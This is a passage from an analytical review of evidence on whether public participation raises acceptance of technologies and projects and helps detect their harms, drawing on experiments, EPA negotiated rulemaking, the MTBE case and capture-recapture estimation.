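The one-point difference among Terwel's students equals about 0.17 on the Swedish scale, a larger effect than most of the Swedish procedures had. The scenario told some students that the board had given interest groups no chance to speak, so the difference reflects both the appeal of consultation and annoyance at its refusal. Terwel's students also had only weak preferences about carbon storage, whereas the Swedish participants had clear ones about religious symbols and class parties. This may help to explain why the students reacted more strongly to the procedure.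 Esaiasson and colleagues cite survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which the procedure made no difference when the issue was important to the people affected. In most disputes about a technology near people's homes, the issue is important to them.

### What a small effect could be worth

Comparing how outcome and procedure affect one person understates how much procedure can help an authority, which cannot give everyone the outcome they want. In a hypothetical town, 60% of residents want a wind farm and 40% do not. Approving it satisfies 20 more people in every 100 than refusing it would. If getting the outcome they want makes people 0.40 more accepting, approval raises the town's average by 0.08 compared with refusal. A procedure that adds 0.10 for everybody does slightly better. If the town were split 80 to 20, choosing the popular option would add 0.24, well above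 the procedure's 0.10.

Defenders of participation can add that the people who sue are those who lose from a decision. If 1,000 residents dislike a decision, their acceptance is normally distributed with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and everyone below 0.10 sues, then about 115 people will go to court. Raising everyone's acceptance by 0.10 cuts the number to 55, and raising it by 0.04, the average in the Swedish experiments, cuts it to 87. If opponents need many contributors to pay for a lawsuit, this reduction could decide whether they bring one. It makes no difference if a single determined plaintiff can stop the project.

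The Swiss and American results give reason to doubt the calculation's assumption that the angriest residents soften as much as everyone else. Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign that procedure had a larger effect on losers than on winners. Their participants only said how willing they were to comply, so nobody knows how many real lawsuits a shift of 0.10 would prevent.

In *Process vs. Outcome*, Werner and Marien (2020) interpret similar evidence more optimistically. They argue that researchers should compare participation with how representatives normally make decisions, not with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. In 12 experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, participants always thought a participatory process was fairer than a representative one, even when they disliked the outcome. In the first experiment's scenario (reproduced in the appendix),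 a municipality had to decide whether to open a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees.

Their point about the comparison is sound, and the result is impressively consistent. But they measured fairness, and in the Swedish classes fairness rose by a full point while acceptance barely changed. The gap might close over time. Esaiasson and colleagues think that fair procedures may slowly build trust in an authority, even if they do little to increase acceptance of any single decision. An experiment on one decision cannot show this, and a developer who builds a single plant in a town and then leaves would not benefit from it.

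### Judging an algorithm

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a similar imbalance when software made the decision. Their participants were 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The workers read that the site was testing an algorithm to decide who earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Each then received a random pass or fail result that appeared to come from the algorithm.

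The researchers also varied the algorithm's error rates. In the biased version, for instance, it misjudged 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, while in the unbiased version the rates were almost equal. They also varied who had designed the algorithm, whether it followed experts' rules or learned from data, how much the organisation published about it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions.

Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale than workers who passed. Bias against particular groups lowered the rating by about 0.4 points. None of the development procedures had a significant effect of its own, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Workers lowered their ratings of a biased algorithm more when its makers had published details of how it worked.

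None of these procedures gave workers a say, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about participation, and workers rated fairness, not acceptance. The closest to participation was a design team that combined computer scientists with other staff. Workers rated its algorithm 0.2 points fairer than one from an outside company, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To test participation directly, researchers could let some workers help set the criteria and then, as Wang and colleagues did, assign passes and fails at random.

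The ratings also show why a developer should not use people's sense of fairness to detect harm. According to the researchers' model, a worker who passed under the biased algorithm would rate that algorithm about 0.6 points fairer than a similar worker who failed under the unbiased algorithm would rate the unbiased one. A company that relied on such ratings could improve its score by passing more people, without reducing the errors against women.

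## Acceptance of real projects and decisions

Most of the people in the experiments on voice were judging decisions that would never affect them. Someone who lives beside a wind farm, or whose company has to pay to comply with a pollution rule, has more at stake and can obstruct the decision or go to court. Studies of real decisions can therefore compare what people say with what they do. But researchers can rarely choose at random which communities get a say, so they find it harder to tell whether participation caused the acceptance they observe.

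Studies also differ in whose acceptance they measure. When a town holds a consultation about a wind farm, some residents attend, others could but don't, and people elsewhere in the country only read about it. Even if everyone who attended is satisfied, a resident who stayed home may still sue the developer.

### Living near a mine, a wind farm or a solar park

*Exploring the effect of procedural fairness on the social license to operate* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies published between 2008 and 2022 on mines and other resource projects. It found that procedural fairness significantly increased community acceptance. The strength of the link differed between developed and developing countries, but not significantly between mining and other industries.

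This meta-analysis concerns fairness rather than participation, so it does not show that giving a community a say makes it more accepting. It also does not establish whether perceived fairness increases acceptance or the reverse. People who welcome a mine may think the procedure fairer for that reason, as the Swedish participants who got their way did. If all ten studies have this problem, the pooled correlation is more precise but still misleading.

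Radtke (2025), in *Barriers and benefits of public participation in energy transitions*, reviews 129 studies from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, mainly on renewable energy projects and power lines. The review classifies the forms of participation organisers offered, from information events to binding votes. Participation tended to build trust and acceptance when people joined early and had real influence. But many organisers only informed or consulted people, and badly designed processes could increase resistance.

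Radtke suspects that a poor process can provoke opposition, but that correcting its faults may not be enough to make people accept a project they do not want. The Swedish school classes showed a similar pattern, as forcing a second vote lowered acceptance while adding a discussion hardly raised it. Some of the obstacles in the review, such as worries about health or tourism, have little to do with the quality of the meetings, and better meetings will not resolve them unless the developer also changes the project, for example by moving the turbines. The review may also exaggerate the damage that bad meetings do, because opponents of a project readily conclude that nobody listened.

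In *Public participation, institutional trust, and distributive justice in wind and solar projects*, Miguel, Robaina and colleagues (2026) surveyed 300 adults in six municipalities in central Portugal, two with wind farms, two with solar parks and two with neither. The main comparison includes only 32 people, 12 who said they had taken part in a public consultation and 20 who said they had not.

| Answer | Took part | Did not take part |
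| --- | --- | --- |
| The project's development took account of my concerns | 10 of 12 (83%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| The area benefits financially | 10 of 12 (83%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| The community shares these benefits fairly (asked only of people who saw benefits) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |

The participants were more positive on every question, but the samples were tiny. If taking part made no difference, a gap at least this large in the participants' favour would still appear about a quarter of the time on any one of these questions. The article describes much larger gaps and states that none of the non-participants thought the distribution fair. Both claims seem to come from reading the rows of the article's own table as columns.

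The survey's statistical models found no significant effect of participation on acceptance or on the harm people expected from the projects, though some of the models used very little data. There was also little opposition for participation to reduce, since only 11 of 116 people felt uncomfortable with their local wind farm and 11 of 108 with their solar park.

Miguel and colleagues put more weight on trust. All 41 people who said they had no confidence in the bodies responsible for the projects were unwilling to contribute any money, a pattern the researchers call "absolute". But the questionnaire apparently offered this answer as a reason for paying nothing, so nobody willing to pay could have chosen it. The figure shows that distrust is a common reason for refusing, as is being unable to afford a contribution (54 people), but not that distrust always leads to refusal.

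### Writing environmental rules together

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally drafts a proposed rule, publishes it for written comment and then issues a final version. In negotiated rule-making, the agency first brings together representatives of the companies, environmental groups, state governments and others the rule would affect, to try to agree on the proposal. The agency then publishes it for comment as usual.

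Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed people involved in eight negotiated rules and six conventional ones, matching the two sets on features such as date, subject, complexity and depth of disagreement. According to the National Academies, the 152 participants rated negotiated rule-making better on 13 of 15 dimensions, including the quality of the scientific analysis and the rule's ability to survive a legal challenge. They rated it worse only on what the rule cost their own organisation, and saw no difference in the EPA's ability to put the rule into practice.

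Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, give more detail on how the two groups saw the process.

| Participants' answers | Negotiated rules | Conventional rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned about the issue, the technical facts or other parties' positions | 62% | 17% |
| The EPA encouraged me to take part | 65% | 33% |
| Everyone who should have been involved was involved | 66% | 52% |
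| Some party had disproportionate influence | 48% | 44% |
| "Consensus" meant what the EPA wanted | 0% | 45% |

Freeman and Langbein use "legitimacy" to mean how acceptable a rule is to the people who helped develop it. Everyone in their study had taken part in one of the two processes, so the study compares more intensive participation with less. It cannot show how either process affected people who did not take part.

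The reasons for the higher ratings partly match those in the experiments. Langbein concluded that participants preferred negotiation mostly because they thought it produced a better rule, and partly because they liked some aspects of the process. In the interviews about negotiated rules, each extra point people gave the rule's benefits for their own organisation was associated with a 0.3-point higher rating of the overall process, on an 11-point scale.

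People were still more satisfied with negotiated rules after the researchers allowed for what each organisation gained, so the process itself may have helped. Greater influence is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two groups reported about the same influence overall. But the EPA did not choose at random which rules to negotiate. People in negotiations named compliance and implementation as the issues more often than people in conventional rule-makings did (58% against 39%), and named the standard itself less often (31% against 52%). People may agree more easily on how to comply with a rule than on how strict it should be. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but an adjustment based on only 14 rules is not very reliable.

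People who have spent months negotiating also have a motive to believe that the effort was worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein reply that satisfaction is valuable whatever its psychological cause, and that 95% of the negotiators still named something they disliked. This is a fair answer if the aim is to satisfy participants, but the cause matters if the aim is to prevent later disputes, because pride in the effort may fade when the first large bill for new equipment arrives.

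### Satisfied negotiators and lawsuits

Advocates of negotiation expected people who helped write a rule to be less likely to sue over it. A federal report, the National Performance Review, said that negotiation had cut the share of EPA rules that ended in court from 80% to 20%. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked the records and found that opponents had challenged 6 of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with 26% of the agency's rules overall and 35% of its major ones. Kerwin and Langbein found about the same litigation rate for negotiated and conventional rules.

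Twelve rules are not enough to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each negotiated rule had the same 35% risk of a lawsuit as other major rules, the chance of six or more being challenged in court would be about 21%. If the risk were 20%, as the federal report said, that chance would be only 2%.

Philip Harter, an early advocate of negotiation, disputed Coglianese's counts and pointed out that none of the challenged rules matched what the negotiators had agreed. The plaintiffs might therefore have sued because the EPA departed from the agreements, or over matters the agreements did not cover. If so, negotiation may work when an agency keeps to the agreement. An agency cannot always promise to do that, because it still has to consider public comments and obey the law.

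An agreement on a rule for cleaner petrol did not prevent a legal challenge. Environmentalists and representatives of the car, oil and renewable-fuel industries reached it after difficult talks, and one report called it a "nearly litigation-proof agreement". According to Coglianese, within ten days of the final rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco asked a court to review it. They objected to a provision under which the EPA would publish each refiner's baseline standards instead of keeping them confidential.

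Participants can be much more satisfied without a visible fall in lawsuits, because it takes only one unhappy organisation to sue. In an invented example, a rule affects 40 organisations and each independently has a 1% chance of suing. The chance of at least one lawsuit is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or 33%, close to the actual rate for major rules. Suppose negotiation halves the risk for the 20 organisations on the committee. The chance of a lawsuit falls only to 26%, a difference that nobody could detect in a dozen rules. Even if no committee member ever sued, the other 20 organisations would leave an 18% chance of a lawsuit.

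Negotiated rules attracted fewer public comments, a milder form of opposition, than conventional rules did, though many of the comments were critical. Smaller groups were also more likely to hesitate before joining a negotiation. In Freeman and Langbein's summary, 42% of environmental respondents found it difficult to decide whether to take part, compared with 23% of business respondents. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found inequality in both negotiated and conventional rulemaking and concluded that the outcomes of negotiated rules may be more unequal. An organisation that cannot spare staff to take part may therefore have more reason to object to the result.

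### The power plant near the Grand Canyon

It is usually impossible to know what an authority would have done without participation. Coglianese describes a case in which the EPA had already published its plan for the Navajo Generating Station, a coal-fired power plant in northern Arizona whose emissions affected visibility in the Grand Canyon.

In February 1991 the EPA proposed that the plant cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted a 90% cut, averaged over three hours. The EPA then arranged talks between these groups and the plant's owners. After two months they agreed on the 90% cut the groups wanted, but averaged over a full year, which gave the owners more flexibility because the plant could make up for a week of high emissions later in the year. The EPA adopted the agreement, and President George H. W. Bush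 attended a ceremony at the canyon to mark it.

Comparing the result with the EPA's published proposal shows what negotiation changed. The EPA might have revised its plan anyway after reading the public comments, but it probably would not have arrived at terms both sides had already endorsed. The negotiators also had good reason to accept the result even if they cared nothing about having a voice, because each side got something it preferred to the EPA's original plan.

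The negotiators had reportedly promised not to challenge a rule that reflected their agreement. The Central Arizona Water Conservation District and four irrigation districts had made no such promise. They bought electricity from the plant and sued because they expected their energy costs to rise. The court upheld the rule about a year and a half after the EPA issued it.

Harter's explanation does not fit this lawsuit, because the EPA had followed the negotiators' recommendations. (The case was not among the 12 in Coglianese's count, because the EPA had not used the formal procedure.) The agreement satisfied the negotiators partly because others would bear some of the cost. Inviting the irrigation districts might have prevented the lawsuit, but it would have made agreement harder to reach.

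Judging a process by its participants' views can overstate its success. In a study of 239 cases of public participation in environmental decisions, described by the National Academies, Beierle and Cayford rated fewer than a quarter of the public meetings and hearings highly successful, compared with more than 90% of the negotiations and mediations. But the more intensive processes sometimes reached consensus by leaving people out or avoiding difficult issues, so they could look more successful to participants than to the rest of society.

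### Trust and cooperation in estuaries

The EPA's National Estuary Program helps officials, fishers, environmental groups and others who manage and use an American estuary plan its protection together. Researchers compared 20 estuaries in the programme with 10 outside it. According to the National Academies, stakeholders in the programme's estuaries reported more trust, fairer treatment and better resolution of conflicts, and thought the policies more effective. But they did worse on a measure of actual cooperation.

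*Collaborative environmental institutions* (Lubell, 2004) reports a slightly less discouraging result. In survey data from more than 800 people, consensus was higher in the programme's estuaries than elsewhere, but cooperation was the same. Interviews about individual projects in 22 estuaries, however, suggested that the programme did increase cooperation on those projects. The evidence is therefore consistently favourable on attitudes but mixed on behaviour.

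The difference may have several causes. Behaviour may be harder to change than opinions. A fishing company can come to respect a conservation group after a year of meetings and still be unable to afford a smaller catch. The programme may also have taken on estuaries with harder problems, in which case cooperation might have been even worse without it. Or the meetings may have made participants feel better about each other without settling much.

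The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, because estuaries were not randomly assigned to the programme. Measuring cooperation before an estuary joined and several years later would help. If cooperation started low and rose faster than in the other estuaries, the programme probably worked despite the unfavourable comparison.

More meeting time also goes with better ratings at contaminated sites, where local advisory boards help the US Department of Energy plan the clean-up of hazardous material, mostly from nuclear weapons production. A review of eight sites, which the National Academies summarise, combined participant surveys with observers' assessments. The two sites where boards met for two days every other month and had both executive and technical committees received high ratings in both 1997 and 2002. Four with the same committees but only three or four hours of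 meetings a month were slightly above average, and the two with neither were at or near the bottom. This is fairly good evidence that the amount of participation matters to those involved. But people are more willing to give up two days for a meeting when relations are already good, and the ratings do not show whether other residents accepted the clean-up plans.

### Persuading people who were not on the panel

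A citizens' panel usually has fewer than a hundred members, so to have much effect on a country's opinion of a technology, it has to win over people who didn't attend. In Arvai's NASA experiment and Terwel's experiments on carbon storage, people were more accepting after reading that an organisation had consulted others. But most of the public may never hear of such a consultation.

Even people who live near a project are often unaware of its formal procedures. In the Portuguese survey, 70 of the 212 people who answered a question about wind energy's effects (33%) knew that their local project had undergone an environmental impact assessment. Such assessments often include a public consultation. Those who knew about the assessment were about as likely to think wind energy could do harm (39%) as those who did not (38%). Low awareness also limits how much a persuasive panel can raise average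 acceptance. If learning about a panel raises acceptance by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only a third of the public learns about it, average acceptance rises by about 0.03.

EP Groningen's *Do people feel that citizen energy assemblies can play a meaningful role* compared members of a real Dutch citizen assembly with the general public. The assembly's 75 members (the University of Groningen mentions only "more than 50" residents) spent four days in early 2023 discussing the country's future energy system. They made 25 recommendations, of which 19 won majority support, and an expert team presented their report to the energy minister. The researchers surveyed the members before and after the discussions, along with 1,000 people from the general population.

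The public found the recommendations acceptable, though not always feasible. They were more neutral than assembly members about whether the assembly had real dialogue, diverse members, careful deliberation and influence on decisions, but still more positive than negative. Both groups doubted that such assemblies produce new knowledge or speed up the energy transition, so they were sceptical of part of the substantive argument. They preferred an advisory role, in which politicians may depart from the recommendations for a valid reason.

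Perlaviciute, Gorter and Muinos (2024) note in *Unveiling citizens' perspective on citizen assemblies among participants and non-participants* that people who join an assembly may already be more favourable to assemblies, so the difference between participants and non-participants should not be credited to taking part. For example, if members rated assemblies at 5.8 out of 7 beforehand and 6.0 afterwards, while the public rated them at 5.0, comparing the groups at the end would suggest a gain of a full point, although the members' own ratings rose by only 0.2.

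The public's approval of the recommendations also doesn't show that the assembly persuaded anyone. The list included affordable energy for everyone, understandable information and a good living environment, which most people would probably have supported even if a civil servant had written them. To measure persuasion, researchers could show the same recommendations to two random groups and tell only one group that they came from a citizens' assembly. The recommendations should include some that people dislike, such as a power line past their own village.

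Influence over decisions was not the main reason people accepted the Dutch assembly, and Perlaviciute and colleagues suggest that dialogue and deliberation may matter more to citizens than power. This seems to conflict with the older Massachusetts surveys, in which the right to inspect a hazardous waste facility changed attitudes more than offers of money did. But the Dutch assembly discussed general conditions for a national energy system, not where to build facilities. People may accept an advisory role in national policy and still want the right to inspect a facility near their homes.

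## Whether finding harms and gaining acceptance go together

Advocates usually promise earlier detection of harm and wider acceptance together, as if a process that delivers one will deliver the other. The best evidence for this link comes from the 239 American environmental cases in which negotiations looked far more successful than public hearings. Beierle and Cayford (2001) explain in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* that they chose the cases by screening more than 1,800 published case studies. Researchers then read each chosen study and scored it, usually as low, medium or high, on more than 100 attributes, five of which measured success among the people who took part.

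| Measure of success | Cases scored | Share scored high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision reflected public values | 195 | 58% |
| The quality of the decision improved | 172 | 68% |
| Participants resolved their conflicts | 165 | 61% |
| Trust in the agencies grew | 86 | 45% |
| Participants learned about the problem | 117 | 77% |

According to the National Academies, each measure was positively correlated with every other. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, with a median of 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The Academies concluded in 2008 that trade-offs between the quality of a decision and its legitimacy are "not inevitable".

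There are good reasons why detection of harm and public acceptance might rise together. Participants who know that poor information leads to bad decisions are unlikely to respect a process that ignores the evidence. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) suggests that distrust itself can help, because opponents check each other's science and expose weak ideas.

### How much the scoring could explain

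Three researchers shared the scoring. They practised in pairs on the same cases until they agreed on two-thirds of the scores. After that, usually only one of them scored each case, judging its quality, conflict and trust from the same written account. An enthusiastic account could therefore have raised all three scores.

A simple model shows how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose a reader's general impression of a case accounts for a share h of the variation in each score, and is unrelated to how well the process really went. If the true correlation between two kinds of success is r, the scores will show a correlation of

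h + (1 − h) × r.

If the true correlation were zero, the general impression would have to account for 46% of the variation to produce the observed median. If it accounted for 20%, the true correlation would be about 0.33. Shared impressions could explain the whole pattern only if they were very strong, but even moderate ones would mean that the real link is noticeably weaker than the observed one. The practice sessions do not rule this out, since two people who read the same favorable account may both score it generously.

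The definitions of success also overlap. In Beierle's account, a decision could score highly for quality if participants thought it better than the alternative, or if some of them gained and nobody lost. Researchers could score 70 cases on such joint gains but only 18 on cost-effectiveness. People who have just settled a dispute are likely to say they gained from it, which raises the scores for both quality and conflict resolution.

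A narrower measure, covering participants' technical training and access to expertise, had a correlation of only 0.22 with the broad quality score. "Quality" in this collection is therefore a loose guide to scientific soundness. The low correlation does not mean the decisions were technically poor, because some well-trained groups had little influence on the result.

None of the five measures counts the harms that participants found. One component of quality comes closest, recording whether participants added information that the agency would otherwise have lacked. They did so in 49 of the 58 cases with usable evidence, but the information might have concerned land use or cost rather than harms. The measures also don't record whether people accepted a particular project. A group that unanimously rejected an incinerator could score high on both quality and conflict resolution. The collection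 therefore supports the more modest conclusion that a process can both inform a decision and settle a dispute.

Beierle and Cayford found 73 negotiations, mediations and similar processes in which participants resolved their conflict. In 36% of them, organisers excluded a group, dissenters left or participants avoided an issue, which made agreement possible or at least easier.

People left out of the process may object later. Near Rochester, New York, a state agency chose 11 people to recommend how to control the deer population, and they reached consensus with little outside input. Protesters came to the press conference, and opponents obtained an injunction that delayed the plan. Someone later used fake pipe bombs to threaten two households that supported the plan.

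### When a discovery lowers acceptance

Suppose a meeting reveals that a new heating system can leak carbon monoxide. People would probably be less willing to have it in their homes, and acceptance would probably recover only if the manufacturer fixed the fault. Whether finding harms and gaining acceptance go together therefore depends heavily on whether developers act on what is found.

To put invented numbers on this, let learning of a harm lower acceptance by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing the developer repair it restores the 0.10 and adds 0.05, because people trust the developer more. If the developer repairs 30% of the harms people name, the average change in acceptance per harm is

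−0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.055.

The developer would have to repair two-thirds of the harms to gain as much acceptance as it would have had without looking for them. A manager whose bonus depended on acceptance, and who expected to repair fewer than that, would do better not to look.

The positive correlations in the 239 cases are compatible with this conflict because they come from comparing different processes. For example, a well-funded consultation might start with 80% of residents in favour and uncover eight harms, each of which lowers support by one percentage point, so that it ends at 72%. A poorly funded one might start at 50%, uncover two such harms and end at 48%. A researcher comparing the two would find that more detection went with more acceptance, even though every discovery had reduced acceptance.

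### Four combinations

A process can find a harm or miss it, and acceptance can rise or fall in either case.

| | Acceptance rises | Acceptance falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm found | Cleaning up a hazardous waste site in New Bedford | Alternatives to sheep testing in Cumbria |
| Harm missed or ignored | Cleaner petrol, among those who negotiated the rule | Cleaner petrol, among drivers in Milwaukee |

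People in New Bedford, Massachusetts, had argued for years about whether to burn contaminated material from a clean-up site. Local residents and officials then formed a group that worked by consensus. Citizens hired a technical adviser, took part in the analysis and contributed their knowledge of the area. Beierle reports that the group settled the controversy and linked the clean-up to the town's economic recovery. The original case study credited the group with "better decisions that reduced risk". Advocates promise this combination of lower risk and public acceptance, though the reduction in risk is the case study author's judgement and not a count of illnesses.

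In Cumbria, acceptance of the measures proposed in 1997 fell because farmers and others had identified their drawbacks.

In 1990 Congress required cleaner-burning petrol in the American cities with the worst smog, and the EPA negotiated the detailed rule with industry and environmental groups. Refiners met the requirement mainly by adding MTBE, which supplies extra oxygen. But underground petrol tanks often leak, and MTBE dissolves easily in water, spreads faster than the other ingredients of petrol and resists breaking down. It had been found in groundwater as early as the mid-1980s, according to a report by the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works.

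In *MTBE*, McGarity (2004) found no mention of this risk in the congressional reports or debates that preceded the law. But in 1985 an Exxon engineer had told a marketing manager how MTBE behaves in groundwater. If anyone raised the danger during the negotiation, the EPA's rule still allowed refiners to use MTBE. By 2001 Santa Monica, California, had closed seven wells that had supplied more than half of its water. Congress removed the requirement for oxygen-rich additives in 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

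The negotiators, many of them traditional adversaries, had agreed on a rule that probably satisfied them better than the EPA's usual procedure would have, although two of the oil interests soon sued over one provision. But Beierle and Cayford quote an account of an EPA hearing in Milwaukee where drivers were furious about having to pay for a deal that nobody had consulted them on. The rule therefore belongs in either of the table's lower cells, depending on whose acceptance one measures. In that account, the drivers were angry about money, so a developer who compensated them might have calmed them without protecting any wells.

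Inviting drivers would probably not have revealed the danger to groundwater either. Water companies would have been better to invite, because their chemists could have asked how the additive behaves when a tank leaks. McGarity recommends broader participation partly for this reason, but doubts that it would have been enough. Some EPA staff already knew that MTBE was reaching groundwater, and in McGarity's view they lacked the political will to act. Oil companies were also using MTBE before the law required cleaner petrol, so some of the pollution would have happened anyway.

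### When people say no

If participants conclude that a technology should not be deployed, involving them has failed as a way to gain acceptance but may have succeeded as a way to prevent harm, if they were right.

Suppose citizens' panels examine 100 technologies, 20 of which would do more harm than good. The panels reject 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 beneficial ones, so two-thirds of their refusals are correct. An evaluator who looked only at acceptance would give them a score of 76%, and would give 100% to panels that approved everything, including all 20 harmful technologies. The eight mistaken refusals also deprive people of the good those technologies would have done. To judge a refusal, the evaluator needs to know what would have happened without it, which may become clear if another town deploys the technology.

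Some refusals do not depend on a prediction of harm. Tawana Petty objected to the police using facial recognition on the residents of a mostly Black city. Better software might address the concern about biased errors, but not the concern about who lives under surveillance. The Allegheny families similarly objected to treating poverty as a risk. These objections are about what is acceptable, so an evaluator cannot confirm or refute them by counting injuries later.

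Public bodies tend to leave such claims out of their records. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and attribute it to agencies deciding how to document participation before anyone has spoken. If this happens often, official records will lack the strongest objections and so make participation and acceptance look more compatible than they are.

Pandey and Saxena want agencies to publish any demands that a system not be deployed, and to bear the burden of justifying the system. They also want a legal power to refuse systems to be in place before any particular one is proposed, as it is in Oakland. They say their argument would be refuted by a case in which good co-design gave a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the research they reviewed, but their own evidence covers only three American systems, all of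 which faced organised opposition.

A legal power to refuse would also make it easier to tell whether residents accept a technology. When a council can renew a contract whatever residents say, residents' silence may mean approval, resignation or exhaustion. If residents could have stopped the contract and chose not to, their silence is better evidence that they accept it.

### Whether acceptance should be the goal

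In *Beyond public acceptance* (2025), Stephanides, Chilvers and colleagues object to treating acceptance as the goal of energy policy. They reviewed research and British policy documents on wind power, removing greenhouse gases from the air, and smart home technology. Much of the policy was based on the assumption that opponents lacked information or needed compensation. Even official advice on consulting communities about onshore wind aimed to "build and maintain support for new projects", which leaves little room for concluding that a project is a bad idea.

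Stephanides and colleagues argue that this approach groups active support, apathy and ambivalence together and hides alternatives to the project. It can also obscure what people object to. Someone who refuses a smart meter may be worried about large companies collecting data from their home, and a leaflet about saving energy does not address that. Stephanides and colleagues would reverse the question and ask how well governments and developers respond to the public, both at each site and across the whole energy system.

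The review's criticism of policy is persuasive, but it claims that its alternative, greater responsiveness, would bring both public support and better outcomes. This is close to the double claim it might have been expected to question. The review cannot test the claim because it uses sources chosen to illustrate different ways of thinking. A developer who cancelled a wind farm in response to residents, for example, would have been highly responsive but won no support for the project.

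People who have to build infrastructure have a serious argument for seeking public acceptance. The British government has said that cutting emissions quickly requires "gaining acceptance for and deploying at scale those technologies that are ready". Residents may compare a proposed wind farm with an empty hill, when the realistic alternative is to keep burning gas. The people harmed by burning gas may live in another country or be too young to attend a meeting.

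Local refusals can also add up to a result that few people want. If a power line must cross 20 districts, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A government could reasonably override some refusals for this reason. It would still have to examine each objection, because a particular route can be unsafe even if the electricity is needed.

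Stephanides and colleagues answer that pressing for acceptance can cause delay, citing resistance to British smart meters, but they do not show that a more responsive programme would have been faster. Still, people in a hurry are tempted to skip awkward questions, and MTBE spread while refiners were rushing to sell cleaner petrol. McGarity sees no reason to think that removing lead from petrol left the United States worse off, even counting the wells contaminated by MTBE. In 1990, a water company could have supported cleaner fuel but opposed MTBE, asking refiners to use another additive such as ethanol, which later replaced MTBE in almost all of the winter fuel programmes.

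## Why the effects are hard to measure, and which studies would measure them

A prevented harm leaves no record, whereas the harms that participants fail to prevent end up in incident databases and court files. Counting incidents therefore makes participation look less useful than it is. For example, if a water company had persuaded refiners not to use the petrol additive MTBE in 1990, some of Santa Monica's wells might never have closed, but nobody would have recorded this as a success. Organisers can also overstate the usefulness of participation, because nobody can disprove their claim to have prevented a disaster.

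Researchers can measure the effects of involving affected people by comparing a technology those people reviewed with similar ones that nobody outside the development team reviewed. They can also estimate how many harms a design contains before anyone changes it, using capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to estimate fish populations.

### Estimating what nobody named

To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist can catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace this method, called capture–recapture, to Petersen's 1896 work on fish migrating into the Limfjord. They point out that it applies to any search by two or more people for a finite number of things.

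Suppose a group of developers names 20 possible harms of a new technology. A group of affected people, working separately, names 15, of which 6 are also on the developers' list. The second group thus named 6 of the first group's 20 harms, or 30%. If it named 30% of all the harms too, the total is 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ harms and m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50.

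The groups named 29 different harms between them (20 + 15 − 6), so an estimated 21 remain unnamed. By this estimate, the developers alone had found 40% of the harms, and adding the second group raised that to 58%.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the counts this calculation needs: the number of faults found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both (here 14, 9 and 6). Organisers often lose this information by having everyone write on the same flip chart. To keep it, they would need to collect each group's list before the groups talk to each other.

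The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The Chapman formula, a common correction for small samples, lowers it from 50 to 47, with a margin of error of about 20 either way. The assumption that the groups search independently is a bigger concern than this margin of error. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) warns that this assumption is often questionable, and that the estimated total is biased when it is false.

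The estimate is too low when both groups notice the same obvious harms. For example, a technology might have 100 harms, of which 20 are obvious and 80 are obscure. Each group has an 80% chance of naming any given obvious harm and a 5% chance of naming any given obscure one. Each group will name about 20 harms, with 13 in common, so the formula gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 ÷ 13 ≈ 31. Together the groups will have named about 27, so the organisers would conclude that they had missed about four harms when they had missed about 73.

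Groups that look in different places cause the opposite error. If nurses mostly notice problems with shifts and engineers mostly notice faults in the code, their lists will overlap little even when each group has found nearly all the problems of its kind, and the formula will overestimate the total. Comparing developers with affected people risks this error, while comparing two panels of similar people risks underestimating the total.

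Using more groups helps. With four groups, there are 16 possible combinations of which groups named a harm, and researchers can observe all but the one in which no group did. The pattern across the other 15 gives some indication of whether certain groups tend to notice the same harms. Software engineers use the method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors.

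Someone also has to check whether the named harms are real. If 5 of the developers' 20 harms and 3 of the other group's 15 are false alarms, and the 6 shared ones are all real, the corrected estimate is 15 × 12 ÷ 6 = 30, so the false alarms had inflated the estimate by 20. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about computer-checked mathematics, derives the size of this error for a simple case. If one list is complete and correct and only half the items on the other are real, the formula gives twice the true total.

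According to the same paper, an early trial of the method in software, by Eick and colleagues, covered 13 reviews in which nobody knew the true number of defects. Harms are even harder to check once developers have acted on a warning. Pilot tests can confirm some warnings, but for the rest, researchers have to rely on harms that developers left in place.

### Who gets consulted

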